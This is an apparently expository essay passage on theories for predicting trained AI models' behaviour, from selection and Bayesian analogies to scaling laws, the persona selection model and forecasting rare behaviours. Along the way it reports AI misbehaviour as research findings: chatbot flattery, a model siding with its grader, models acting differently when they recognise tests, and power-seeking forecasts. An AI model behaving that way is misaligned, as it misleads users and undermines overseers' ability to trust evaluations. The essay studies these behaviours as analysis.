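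The immune system is a better example of the approach's success. In 1957 the immunologist Macfarlane Burnet proposed that the body already contains many kinds of immune cells, each making one kind of antibody, and that an infection causes the matching cells to multiply. In a leading rival theory, the invading substance acted as a mould for the antibody. Experiments soon supported Burnet's prediction that each cell makes only one kind of antibody. This was a success for selectionist thinking, but the prediction came from Burnet's specific proposal about cells. The general selectionist account would have been just as compatible with cells that each made several kinds.

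### Selection and Bayes' rule

A more exact way to connect selection with learning is to compare their equations. Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis:

new probability = old probability × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ overall probability of the evidence)

The replicator equation describes how selection changes the share of a population that belongs to each type:

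new share = old share × (fitness of the type ÷ average fitness)

Suppose a researcher is unsure whether a chatbot flatters from habit, to win approval or to earn reward. She sees it become blunt with a user who dislikes flattery, which is most likely if it flatters to win approval. In a separate example, a company runs three versions of a chatbot, A, B and C. On average, a copy of A leaves 3 successors, a copy of B leaves 7 and a copy of C leaves 2.

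| Hypothesis, or version | Old probability, or share | Probability of the evidence | Successors per copy | New probability, or share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit, or A | 50% | 0.3 | 3 | 37.5% |
| Approval, or B | 30% | 0.7 | 7 | 52.5% |
| Reward, or C | 20% | 0.2 | 2 | 10% |

The overall probability of the evidence is 0.4 and the average number of successors is 4, so the two calculations give the same result. They still agree if the researcher makes a second, independent observation of the same kind and the company runs a second generation with the same fitnesses. The figures then become 22.5%, 73.5% and 4%.

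Harper points out that Bayes' rule is formally a special case of the replicator equation, so the likeness between them is mostly a reason to see reasoning as a form of evolution, rather than evolution as a form of reasoning. The replicator equation is more general because a type's fitness can depend on the whole population, as it did when the spread of flattery reduced trust in every chatbot. In Bayes' rule, the probability of some evidence under one hypothesis does not depend on how probable the other hypotheses are. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (Akyıldız, 2017) makes the same point.

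*Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) adds that the correspondence holds only for infinite populations without mutation. With mutation, the equation no longer has the form of a Bayesian update. The paper cites the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who stressed that Bayesian updating is a special case of the replicator equation, not the reverse. Many other processes follow the equation too. If someone has three savings accounts with different interest rates, each account's share of the total changes by the same formula, although no learning is involved.

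The equation can also describe a single agent learning by trial and error, a result that *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) credits to Börgers and Sarin, and to Sato and Crutchfield. The "shares" are then the agent's probabilities of choosing each action, and actions that do better than average become more probable. This gives the training claim some mathematical support. But the basic equation treats each action as separate, so it leaves out the by-products that arise because all of a network's answers depend on the same weights.

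### Frank's law

The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank has derived a more ambitious equation from the Price equation. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes it as:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here θ is either the average value of a trait in a population or the value of a weight in a network, and Δθ is its change in one step. The force, f, is the slope of performance, or how much performance improves per unit increase in θ. The metric, M, determines how far a given slope moves θ. The bias, b, covers systematic changes from other sources, and the noise, ξ, covers random changes that average to zero.

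The derivation for a single trait goes roughly like this:

1. In the Price equation, the part of the change due to selection is the covariance between relative fitness and the trait.
2. Plot relative fitness against the trait and draw the best-fitting straight line. Its slope is f. By the definition of such a line, the covariance equals the variance of the trait multiplied by f, so M is the variance.
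3. The change between parent and offspring becomes b, and ξ is added for chance.
4. Now let the variants become more and more alike until only one set of values remains. The slope of the line becomes an ordinary gradient. The variance shrinks to nothing, so M has to come from somewhere else, such as a step size that a programmer chooses.

The two chatbots from the earlier Price equation example show how the terms work. They were equally common. One had a flattery score of 0.20 and left one successor, and the other had a score of 0.60 and left three. The variance in flattery is 0.04. Relative fitness rises from 0.5 to 1.5 as flattery rises by 0.40, so the slope is 2.5. Selection therefore raises average flattery by 0.04 × 2.5 = 0.10. Retraining adds a bias of −0.15, so the total change is −0.05, as before. A weight in a network would also move by 0.10 if its gradient were 2.5 and the step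 size were 0.04.

The likeness weakens after one generation. Flattering chatbots then outnumber blunt ones by three to one, so the variance falls to 0.03 and the same slope would move the population less, but the network's step size stays at 0.04 until somebody changes it. The table compares a species with a network trained by Adam, a popular version of gradient descent.

| Term | Species | Network trained by Adam |
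|---|---|---|
| Force | How relative fitness varies with traits among existing individuals | The gradient, estimated from a batch of examples |
| Metric | The variances and covariances of traits in the population | A step size, adjusted for how large each weight's recent gradients were |
| Bias | Mutation and other systematic changes between parent and offspring | Momentum, which carries earlier movements forward |
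| Noise | Accidents of survival and reproduction | The random choice of examples |

The metric matters most for the comparison. Selection cannot change a trait that has the same value in every individual, however useful a change would be, because the trait's variance is zero. A neural network can improve even if no other versions of it exist.

Learning algorithms also differ in their metrics. If one weight has had a steady gradient of 10 and another a steady gradient of 0.1, plain gradient descent moves the first 100 times as far as the second, whereas Adam moves both by about the same amount. As the example of the two weights u and v showed, such a difference can lead to networks that fit the same training data but behave differently on other inputs.

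Frank's equation covers natural selection, Bayes' rule and most of the algorithms used in machine learning. It rules out nothing, and Frank says it is "not an empirical hypothesis". Even if a faulty disk scrambled a tenth of a network's weights, the equation would still cover the change, as bias or noise. The equation is useful as a common notation, and it shows exactly where a comparison between evolution and training fails. Frank also hopes it will help researchers apply advances in one field to others, though the equation doesn't predict that this will happen.

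Ideas cross between the fields. In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin suggested that learning could speed up evolution even if nobody inherits what their parents learned. Hinton and Nowlan illustrated this with a computer model in 1987. In Frank's simplified version, each individual inherits a string of 20 zeros and ones, and only one string in about a million has any advantage. Selection alone therefore has almost no differences to act on. But if individuals can try out random changes during their lives, those born close to the right string are more likely to find it and so leave more offspring, which lets selection favour strings that are merely close. This result depends on details such as how many changes an individual can try.

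In *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, Erden and Faltings (2025) argue that machine learning shares the gaps of twentieth-century evolutionary theory, which treated adaptation as gradual change in a population and largely ignored how bodies develop. One of their examples is that a network trained on a new task often loses its skill at an old one. They propose learning systems with more internal structure, modelled on how organisms develop. If such systems succeeded, that would not show that one theory explains both networks and animals.

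### The law of increasing functional information

Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023) propose a new law of nature in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*. The law would apply to any system whose parts can combine in very many ways, as long as some process keeps generating new combinations and some combinations last longer than others because of what they do. Their examples include stars, minerals, living things and computer code. In the case of minerals, about 20 formed around ageing stars before there were any planets, and Earth now has more than 5,900.

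Selection for function does not require reproduction. A mineral's "function" can simply be to remain stable. *The Role of Selection for Function in Aging and Chronic Diseases* adopts this idea and treats Darwinian selection as a special case, but acknowledges that the word "function" may mislead.

The proposed law is that a system's functional information increases if many of its configurations undergo selection for one or more functions. For a chosen function, functional information in bits is:

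I = −log₂(fraction of possible configurations that perform the function at least as well)

This is the same calculation as Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power when all outcomes count equally. Wong and colleagues give the example of a short RNA molecule that speeds up a chemical reaction. With four possible letters in each of ten positions, there are 4^10, or 1,048,576, sequences. If no other sequence works as well as the molecule in question, its functional information is 20 bits. If 1,024 sequences work as well, including the molecule itself, it is 10 bits.

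Functional information depends on which configurations count as possible. If a fifth letter became available but never improved a molecule's function, the number of sequences would rise to about 9.8 million. The functional information of the single best molecule would rise from 20 bits to 23.2, though the molecule would do the same thing as before. Wong and colleagues accept that functional information can rise because the range of possibilities expands. They also acknowledge that nobody can currently calculate it for most complex systems, since that would require knowing how well every possible configuration performs.

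Functional information is easy to calculate for one engineered system, the small network with seven inputs that Mingard and colleagues studied. The network could learn any of 2^128 rules, of which 2^64 fit all 64 training examples. If each rule counts as one configuration, a network that fits the examples has 64 bits of functional information for that task. Every rule that fits gives the same value, even one that gets all the other inputs wrong, so the measure doesn't help predict how the network will generalise.

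It is unclear what the law rules out. Read literally, it seems to be false for the average member of a population. In the earlier example of copying errors, a population that starts with only flattering chatbots becomes mostly blunt, even though selection favours flattery throughout. A defender could reply that selection has to be strong enough to overcome the errors. But if the law applies only when selection improves a function, and the range of possibilities stays the same, the definition of functional information guarantees that it will not fall.

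Wong and colleagues offer one forecast, about Saturn's moon Titan. Sunlight breaks up methane in Titan's atmosphere and releases hydrogen, some of which seems to disappear at the surface. They suggest that acetylene, another product of this breakdown, may form graphene there. Graphene holds hydrogen well, so the stored hydrogen could react to form new methane and help the atmosphere last. NASA's planned Dragonfly mission could look for the graphene.

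Nobody knows yet whether there is graphene on Titan. Finding it would be interesting but weak evidence for the law, because chemists have already grown graphene from acetylene in laboratories and might explain its presence on Titan without any general principle of selection. Failing to find it would also count little against the law, since Wong and colleagues call graphene only one possible outcome consistent with it.

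### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston starts from the fact that living things have to stay within certain limits. A fish has to stay in water, and being on a riverbank is a very improbable state for it. Friston defines "surprise" as the negative logarithm of the probability of what an organism senses. To survive, an organism must keep its average surprise low. In its broadest form, his free energy principle is that anything which persists and remains distinct from its surroundings will behave as if it were keeping surprise low. It can do this by improving its internal model of the world or by acting on the world.

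Surprise is often hard to calculate, so the theory works with free energy, which is never lower than surprise. Leaving out a term that depends only on the evidence, Frank's version amounts to:

free energy = distance of the new beliefs from the old − average log probability that the new beliefs give the evidence

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appeared in the model of growth regret. For the researcher with three hypotheses about the chatbot, the free energy is 1.03 if she ignores the evidence and keeps her old beliefs. If she becomes certain that the chatbot wants approval, it is 1.56, because she has moved too far from her old beliefs. If she follows Bayes' rule, it is 0.92, which is the lowest possible value and equals the surprise. A brain that reduced its free energy would therefore be doing something close to Bayesian reasoning. Friston extends this to action,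 arguing that an agent should prefer actions whose likely results match its preferences, and also actions from which it will learn something.

Critics object that the free energy principle fits every system that persists, so it can't predict how a particular one will behave. They ask why animals, if they minimise surprise, don't stay in a dark, silent room where nothing surprising happens. The usual answer is that an animal expects to eat and move about, so staying in the room would soon surprise it. That is reasonable, but it depends heavily on which expectations a theorist attributes to the animal. A theorist who chooses them after watching the animal can make any behaviour unsurprising, just as any behaviour maximises some reward.

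Friston and other defenders largely accept that no experiment could refute the principle itself. They compare it to the principle of least action, from which physicists derive equations of motion. They think experiments should test particular models built on the principle. Frank agrees that such models can lead to testable hypotheses about sequences of behaviour. For instance, a maze might contain a signal that shows a rat where the food is. A model with preferences and beliefs fixed beforehand could predict that the rat will check the signal while it is unsure of the location and go straight to the food once it has learned it.

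This is a fair defence of the research, but it means giving up the claim that the principle alone predicts behaviour. Correct predictions in the maze would support the model of the rat, and a rival model in which the rat values information, without reference to free energy, might predict the same visits.

### Filling in the terms

A very general equation can still be part of a predictive theory. Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, would fit any path if physicists could choose the force afterwards. It predicts the Moon's orbit because a separate law specifies the force of gravity.

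Frank's equation can work in a similar way if someone measures its terms in advance, as a company could for its chatbots. But the measurements would apply only to that population, and the variance would soon change. Nobody could use them to work out the gradient or the metric inside any one network. Even someone who knew both could calculate only how the next training step would change the weights. To predict the network's answers to unfamiliar questions, they would also need to know how its behaviour depends on those weights.

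A narrower theory can be more useful for prediction. The bias towards simple forms covers less than universal Darwinism or the free energy principle, but it rules out more outcomes, and Mingard and colleagues used a version of it to predict what small networks would learn. The strength of the bias depends on the system, though, so researchers would have to measure it again for each language model.

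## How well can the behaviour of a trained model be predicted?

Several methods make testable predictions about particular models. Some predict a model's average error, while others predict where it will make mistakes, how training on one task will affect performance on another, or how often it will misbehave.

### Scaling laws

The best-tested predictions concern average error on text. In pretraining, the error on each token (a word or piece of a word) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. Before building a large network, developers train a series of smaller ones, fit a formula to their errors and extend it. A common version of this formula, known as a scaling law, is:

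L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the average error, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the error that would remain with unlimited weights and text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated that E is 1.69, A is 406.4, B is 410.7, α is 0.34 and β is 0.28. These values give the following predictions.

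| Weights | Tokens of text | Predicted average error | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.58 | 7.6% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.13 | 11.9% |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 14.4% |

The last row describes Chinchilla, a network that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their analysis. They had concluded that DeepMind's earlier network Gopher had too many weights for the amount of text it learned from. Chinchilla used about the same amount of computation as Gopher, but had a quarter of the weights and learned from more than four times as much text. It did better on a wide range of tests.

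The general shape of the curve is better established than the exact numbers. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling. Of these, 45 fitted a power law, the type of formula used here, but most left out details needed to reproduce the result. Studies have also disagreed about the best ratio of training text to model weights.

Predicting what a model can do is harder. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how well a model's error on text predicts its score on particular tasks. In favourable cases, the relationship is:

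score = a × e^(cx) + b

Here x is the error on a sample of text, and researchers fit a, b and c separately for each task. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, as models improved at predicting text, scores got worse, rose and fell, varied erratically, showed no trend, or suddenly jumped.

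The results also depended on details of the method. Scores on a test of common sense followed a clean curve in one study but not in another, which used fewer answer choices and differed in other ways. Measuring error on computer code instead of web text could change which of two training datasets seemed better. Some irregularity may come from the measurements themselves. One task, for example, seemed to show no trend only because the models compared had similar errors. Lourie and colleagues accept that better techniques might make more tasks predictable.

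*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a more encouraging result. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that pretraining error corresponds to ability as long as the pretraining data stays the same, even if the network's size or design changes. The data matters partly because models learn common tasks first. In *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), researchers inserted an artificial task into the training text at different frequencies. Larger models learned much rarer versions of it than smaller ones did. Models also did worse when the examples came in widely spaced bunches than when the same number came steadily.

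Average error is a poor guide to flattery, because two networks with almost identical errors could differ greatly in how much they flatter. Suppose one token in 10,000 decides whether a reply will flatter, and the probability a network gives the correct token there falls from 90% to 10%. Its average error rises by about 0.0002, roughly a thousandth of the difference between the last two rows of the table.

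### Predicting mistakes from the training task

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tried to predict which questions would be hard for language models by considering what pretraining requires. Biologists reason similarly when they expect a bird that lives on buried seeds to have a good memory for places. A network that predicts the next word of internet text has to learn which sequences of words are common, so McCoy and colleagues inferred that it would make more mistakes when the correct answer was an unlikely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood should not matter.

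They explain this with Bayes' rule. The probability of an output, given an input, is proportional to:

(probability of the input given the output) × (probability of the output as text)

Suppose a network is decoding a cipher, and the correct sentence seems to fit the letters nine times as well as a near miss. If both sentences are equally common in text, the correct one gets a probability of 90%. If the near miss is 100 times as common, the correct one gets only about 8%. A perfect decoder would rule out the near miss however common it was, but networks rarely give an alternative zero probability.

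McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 tasks. In one, the models had to decode messages by moving every letter 13 places back in the alphabet. Some messages were likely sentences, taken from a news site. The researchers made unlikely ones by replacing some words with less probable words of the same length, then shuffling most of the sentence. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely messages and 13% of the unlikely ones. Both models could spell individual words almost perfectly, so not knowing the letters in words can't fully explain the difference. Both also did worse with a shift of two places, which is no more complicated but about 60 times rarer online.

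This is a successful prediction, because equal accuracy on both sets of messages would have counted against it. But it is only comparative, since McCoy and colleagues expected unlikely answers to be harder and did not claim that models could never produce them.

The pattern was weaker in o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason step by step before answering, but did not disappear. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) report in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that o1's accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It did about equally well on common and rare versions of the original tasks, but did better on the common versions when the tasks were harder, such as sorting words that all began with the same letter. It also used far more reasoning on some rare versions even when its accuracy was nearly the same.

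*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) compared English words with nonsense words. With a shift of three places, GPT-4o got 82% of the English examples exactly right and 16% of the nonsense ones. When decoding nonsense, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, often expressed doubt about correct steps because the result was not English, and ran out of space before answering. DeepSeek-R1 expressed similar doubt about the one nonsense example it was given to decode, but got it right. Nonsense words may also be harder because they break into unfamiliar tokens, so these results alone are weaker evidence than the earlier experiments, which controlled for this.

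In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on three sets of 500 chess positions. The first set was common in games between masters, the second came from random legal moves, and the third had pieces scattered at random. All the models played worse and made more illegal moves as the positions became less familiar, though the rules stayed the same. With little or no reasoning, they played the scattered positions about as well as a player choosing legal moves at random.

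Scattered positions may be harder for any player, for example because the kings are more exposed, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole decline. Pleiss and colleagues also ran Claude and Gemini at their lowest reasoning settings, and found that more reasoning improved GPT-5's play. Their results support the prediction that models do better on familiar material, but don't show how well current models can play when they reason at length.

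### Fit and complexity

Many different networks can do well on the same training task. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how a learner that follows Bayes' rule chooses between them. It compares regions of possible weight settings by their free energy, which is approximately:

F = nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the lowest average error in the region, and λ, the learning coefficient, measures complexity. The learner gives most of its probability to the region with the lowest F. A region can therefore have the lowest F because it fits the data well or because it is simple.

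A region counts as simple if the weights can move a long way within it without increasing the error much. Suppose a single weight w has its best value at zero. If the error rises as w², the weight can move 0.01 in either direction before the error reaches 0.0001. If the error rises as w⁴, the weight can move 0.1. The range of good settings is ten times as wide in the second case, and λ is 1/4 instead of 1/2. The bias towards simple rules in small networks has a similar explanation, since more weight settings produce those rules.

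Suppose a simple solution has an error of 0.50 and a λ of 5, while a complicated one has an error of 0.45 and a λ of 50.

| Training examples | Free energy of the simple solution | Free energy of the complicated solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 535 | 795 |
| 8,100 | 4,095 | 4,095 |
| 20,000 | 10,050 | 9,495 |

As the number of examples, n, increases, accuracy matters more relative to complexity, because n grows much faster than log n. The odds switch abruptly, from about 85 to 1 in favour of the simple solution at 8,000 examples to about 85 to 1 against it at 8,200.

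Some researchers expect ordinary training to go through similar stages, with the network moving from simple, less accurate solutions to complicated, more accurate ones. In 2024, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ throughout the training of a small language model. They divided training into periods by how λ was changing, and these periods coincided with changes in the network's internal structure and behaviour.

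That is evidence that λ measures something important, but the researchers identified the new abilities by studying the network, not by deriving them from the formula. The formula also describes a Bayesian learner, whereas gradient descent follows a single path and may stay in one region after a better one becomes available. To predict flattery, someone would have to estimate λ for flattering and honest solutions before training, and show that the estimates predicted which solution a network would reach.

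### The assistant as a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay published by Anthropic, that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. In their account, later training selects and refines one of these characters, the assistant, and its traits largely determine how the resulting chatbot behaves. They do not claim that the idea is new.

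A simple rule for predicting the effects of training is to expect the assistant to become more like the sort of character who would give the answers it is trained on. One way to make the rule exact is to treat training examples as evidence in Bayes' rule. Suppose a network initially assigns a 20% probability to the assistant being a people-pleaser and 80% to it being a tactful expert. A people-pleaser would praise a weak business plan 60% of the time, and an expert 10% of the time. After one training example of such praise, the probability that the assistant is a people-pleaser rises to 60%, and after two it rises to 90%.

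The prediction covers more than business plans. A people-pleaser would also back down when a user disputes a correct sum, so the chatbot should do so more often even if no training example involved sums. If the user had asked for an encouraging speech to practise on, the same praise would be weak evidence of the assistant's character, and the effect should be much smaller.

Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why training on insecure code can make a model broadly malicious, and why permission in the prompt reduces the effect. They also cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on text saying that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Evidence from inside networks also supports this reasoning. Researchers made an assistant flatter people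 by adding an internal feature that is active when people flatter one another in the training text.

Most of this evidence came before the explanation, which fits other findings less well. The documents about villains that Vetter and colleagues used did not reliably make models misaligned. Yao and colleagues found that two kinds of sycophancy appeared at different stages of training, so sycophancy may not be a single trait that belongs to a single character.

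The account can also be made to fit too many results. Models make some very unhuman mistakes, such as saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network is trying to simulate a competent assistant but lacks the ability to do it properly. That is plausible, but if unhuman behaviour can be put down to poor acting while humanlike behaviour counts as evidence for the character, it is hard to say what would refute the account. Similarly, one could describe o3's tendency to side with its grader as the trait of a character who wants good marks. A description of the character counts as a prediction only if it is given before the test.

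Critics also doubt that the assistant character accounts for all of a model's behaviour. On one view, the network has goals of its own and plays the assistant only as a means to them. Outside the format of a conversation, trained models mostly just continue the document in front of them, which Marks and colleagues think counts against strong versions of this view. But they report an exception, in which they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message about a coin flip and stopped it just before the result. Heads would lead to a task the model liked and tails to one it disliked. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many versions of this test, the pretrained network had no such preference on average, so later training had changed how the network wrote the user's words as well as the assistant's.

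They also describe an intermediate possibility that fits the example of the flattering chatbot. If a company trains a network to keep users engaged, the network might learn to switch to whichever character a user seems to enjoy. The system as a whole would pursue engagement although none of its characters wanted it. Someone who studied each character separately would not discover this.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They expect that much larger amounts of later training could make models less like characters from pretraining, since networks that start from random weights can learn to play chess well without imitating anyone. Even a correct description of the character may not predict how a model behaves when its traits conflict. Two assistants could both be kind and honest in ordinary conversations, but differ in which trait they put first when an honest answer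 would hurt.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

A company may want to know how often a finished model will misbehave without needing to know why. Testing alone is a poor guide if the model will answer millions of questions after release and the company can test only thousands. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a way to extrapolate from the tests:

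1. Choose a behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical.
2. For each test question, estimate the probability p that the model's answer will show that behaviour. This can be far too small to notice in a few attempts.
3. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
4. Look at the questions with the highest scores. Among these, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score tends to fall in a straight line.
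5. Extend the line to estimate the highest score in a much larger set of questions.

Suppose the worst of 1,000 test questions has a probability of 0.01%, and the line shows that each tenfold increase in questions raises the highest score by 0.5.

| Number of questions | Forecast probability for the worst question |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.4% |
| 100,000 | 3.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 13% |

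If the company ran each of its 1,000 questions once, it would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But it should still expect about one question in a million to produce the behaviour at least 13% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of model behaviour on question sets up to 1,000 times as large as those used to make the forecasts. The behaviours included helping with dangerous chemistry and trying to gain power. Most forecasts came within a factor of ten of the measured risk, which is accurate enough to be useful in safety testing, where testers would otherwise often assume that a behaviour nobody has seen will not occur.

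The method works only if the later questions are of the same kind as the test questions. A user who searches for a harmful answer is not drawing questions at random, and a model that recognises tests may behave differently after release. The company also has to specify in advance which behaviour it wants to forecast. For the flattering chatbot, it could forecast how often the worst question would lead to praise for a dangerous medical plan. That forecast would apply only to the version tested, so a retrained chatbot would need new tests.

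### What a general framework would need

Each of these methods uses only part of the information relevant to a model's behaviour. A general framework would need at least five inputs: the data, the reward, the inductive bias of the training procedure, selection among deployed models, and the model's reasoning at run time. These inputs lead to different predictions about the flattering chatbot.

| Input | Prediction | Measurement |
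|---|---|---|
| Data | The chatbot flatters most on subjects where people's writing does, such as a friend's poem, and least on subjects such as mathematical proofs | Compare flattery across subjects in the pretrained network |
| Reward | Flattery rises where raters prefer it and the network already produces it sometimes | Train two copies from the same weights, one with ratings that penalise flattery |
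| Inductive bias | Flattery learned on one subject spreads to others to a degree that depends on the network and the training method | Reward praise for business plans only, test on disputed sums, and repeat with different training methods |
| Selection among deployed models | Flattering versions become the basis for more later versions | Record which versions developers build on, and how much flattery changes when they retrain each one |
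| Reasoning at run time | Flattery changes when the chatbot's beliefs about its consequences change | Train copies on documents that describe different scoring rules, then give them the same questions |

To study selection among deployed models, developers who keep records of each lineage could use the Price equation to separate the effect of copying from that of retraining. For reasoning at run time, the measurement adapts Højmark and colleagues' test for reward-seeking. Testing whether the chatbot wants approval rather than reward would need documents that describe users who dislike flattery but leave the scoring rule unchanged.

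The inputs also interact, so a framework needs rules for combining them. There is an exact rule for data and reward in an idealised form of preference training that rewards high-scoring answers and penalises departures from the starting network:

new odds of a flattering answer = old odds × e^(d/β)

The difference d is how much higher the flattering answer scores than the honest one, and β is the strength of the penalty. If the two answers score the same, the odds stay as they were after pretraining and fine-tuning.

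Suppose a company trains one network on ordinary text and another on text with much of the flattery removed, then gives both the same preference training.

| Training text | Flattery before preference training | Flattery afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 65% |
| Much of the flattery removed | 10% | 45% (predicted) |

In the first network, preference training multiplies the odds of flattery by about 7.4. The company could therefore measure three of the figures and predict the fourth before training the second network to please raters. If the second network then flattered 60% of the time, the rule would have failed. Preference training might have strengthened a people-pleasing character that remained after the text was removed, or the training might have been far from the ideal case.

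Even a correct prediction would apply only to questions like those in the preference training, because the rule treats each question separately. To predict how the chatbot would answer an unfamiliar question, the company would also have to know how far flattery spreads from one subject to another in that network, and whether the chatbot works out what flattery will achieve.
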